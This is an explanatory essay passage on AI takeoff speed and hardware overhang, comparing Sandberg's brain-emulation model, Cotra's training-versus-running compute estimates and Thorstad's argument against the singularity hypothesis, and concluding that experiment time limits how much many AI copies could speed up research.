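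The same reasoning applies to emulation. In Sandberg's 2014 model, when hardware arrives last, $1 million buys at most one emulation and sometimes only a thousandth of one. When scanning or neuroscience arrives last, it can buy hundreds, or billions in the most extreme quarter of scenarios. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take the extreme cases, which occur when the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple and the scientific breakthrough comes very late. The hardware-limited cases also give more warning, because researchers would emulate small animals while waiting for computers big enough for a human. A late breakthrough in neuroscience might surprise everyone after years when the field seemed to make no progress.

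The claim that early transitions must be gradual is weaker for today's AI, because training a system takes far more computing than running it. In Cotra's short-horizon case, training takes 10^32 operations and the finished system needs 10^16 operations per second. Training it in 10^7 seconds, about four months, would require 10^25 FLOP/s, and the same computers could then run a billion copies. Even an early, hardware-limited system could therefore arrive with a huge number of copies.

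The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that so much hardware would make AI vastly more intelligent. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that predictions of explosive self-improvement rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth. According to a *Summary* of the paper, exponential increases in computing power have usually brought only linear improvements in performance in fields such as chess, Go and weather forecasting. Although the number of transistors on a chip has grown 33-million-fold in fifty years, nobody thinks computers have become 33 million times more intelligent.

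This is a good reply to Sandberg's assumption that an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to its hardware. It is a weaker reply to the point about copies, since a thousand systems, each only as capable as a person, could do a great deal of work. But Sandberg's own account of research suggests a limit on what the copies could achieve. If ten thousand human researchers can't do ten years' work in one year, a thousand copies of an AI researcher would also have to wait for experiments to finish. Running the copies faster would shorten their thinking but not the laboratory work, so the overhang should matter most in fields where the experiments run on computers, including AI research.
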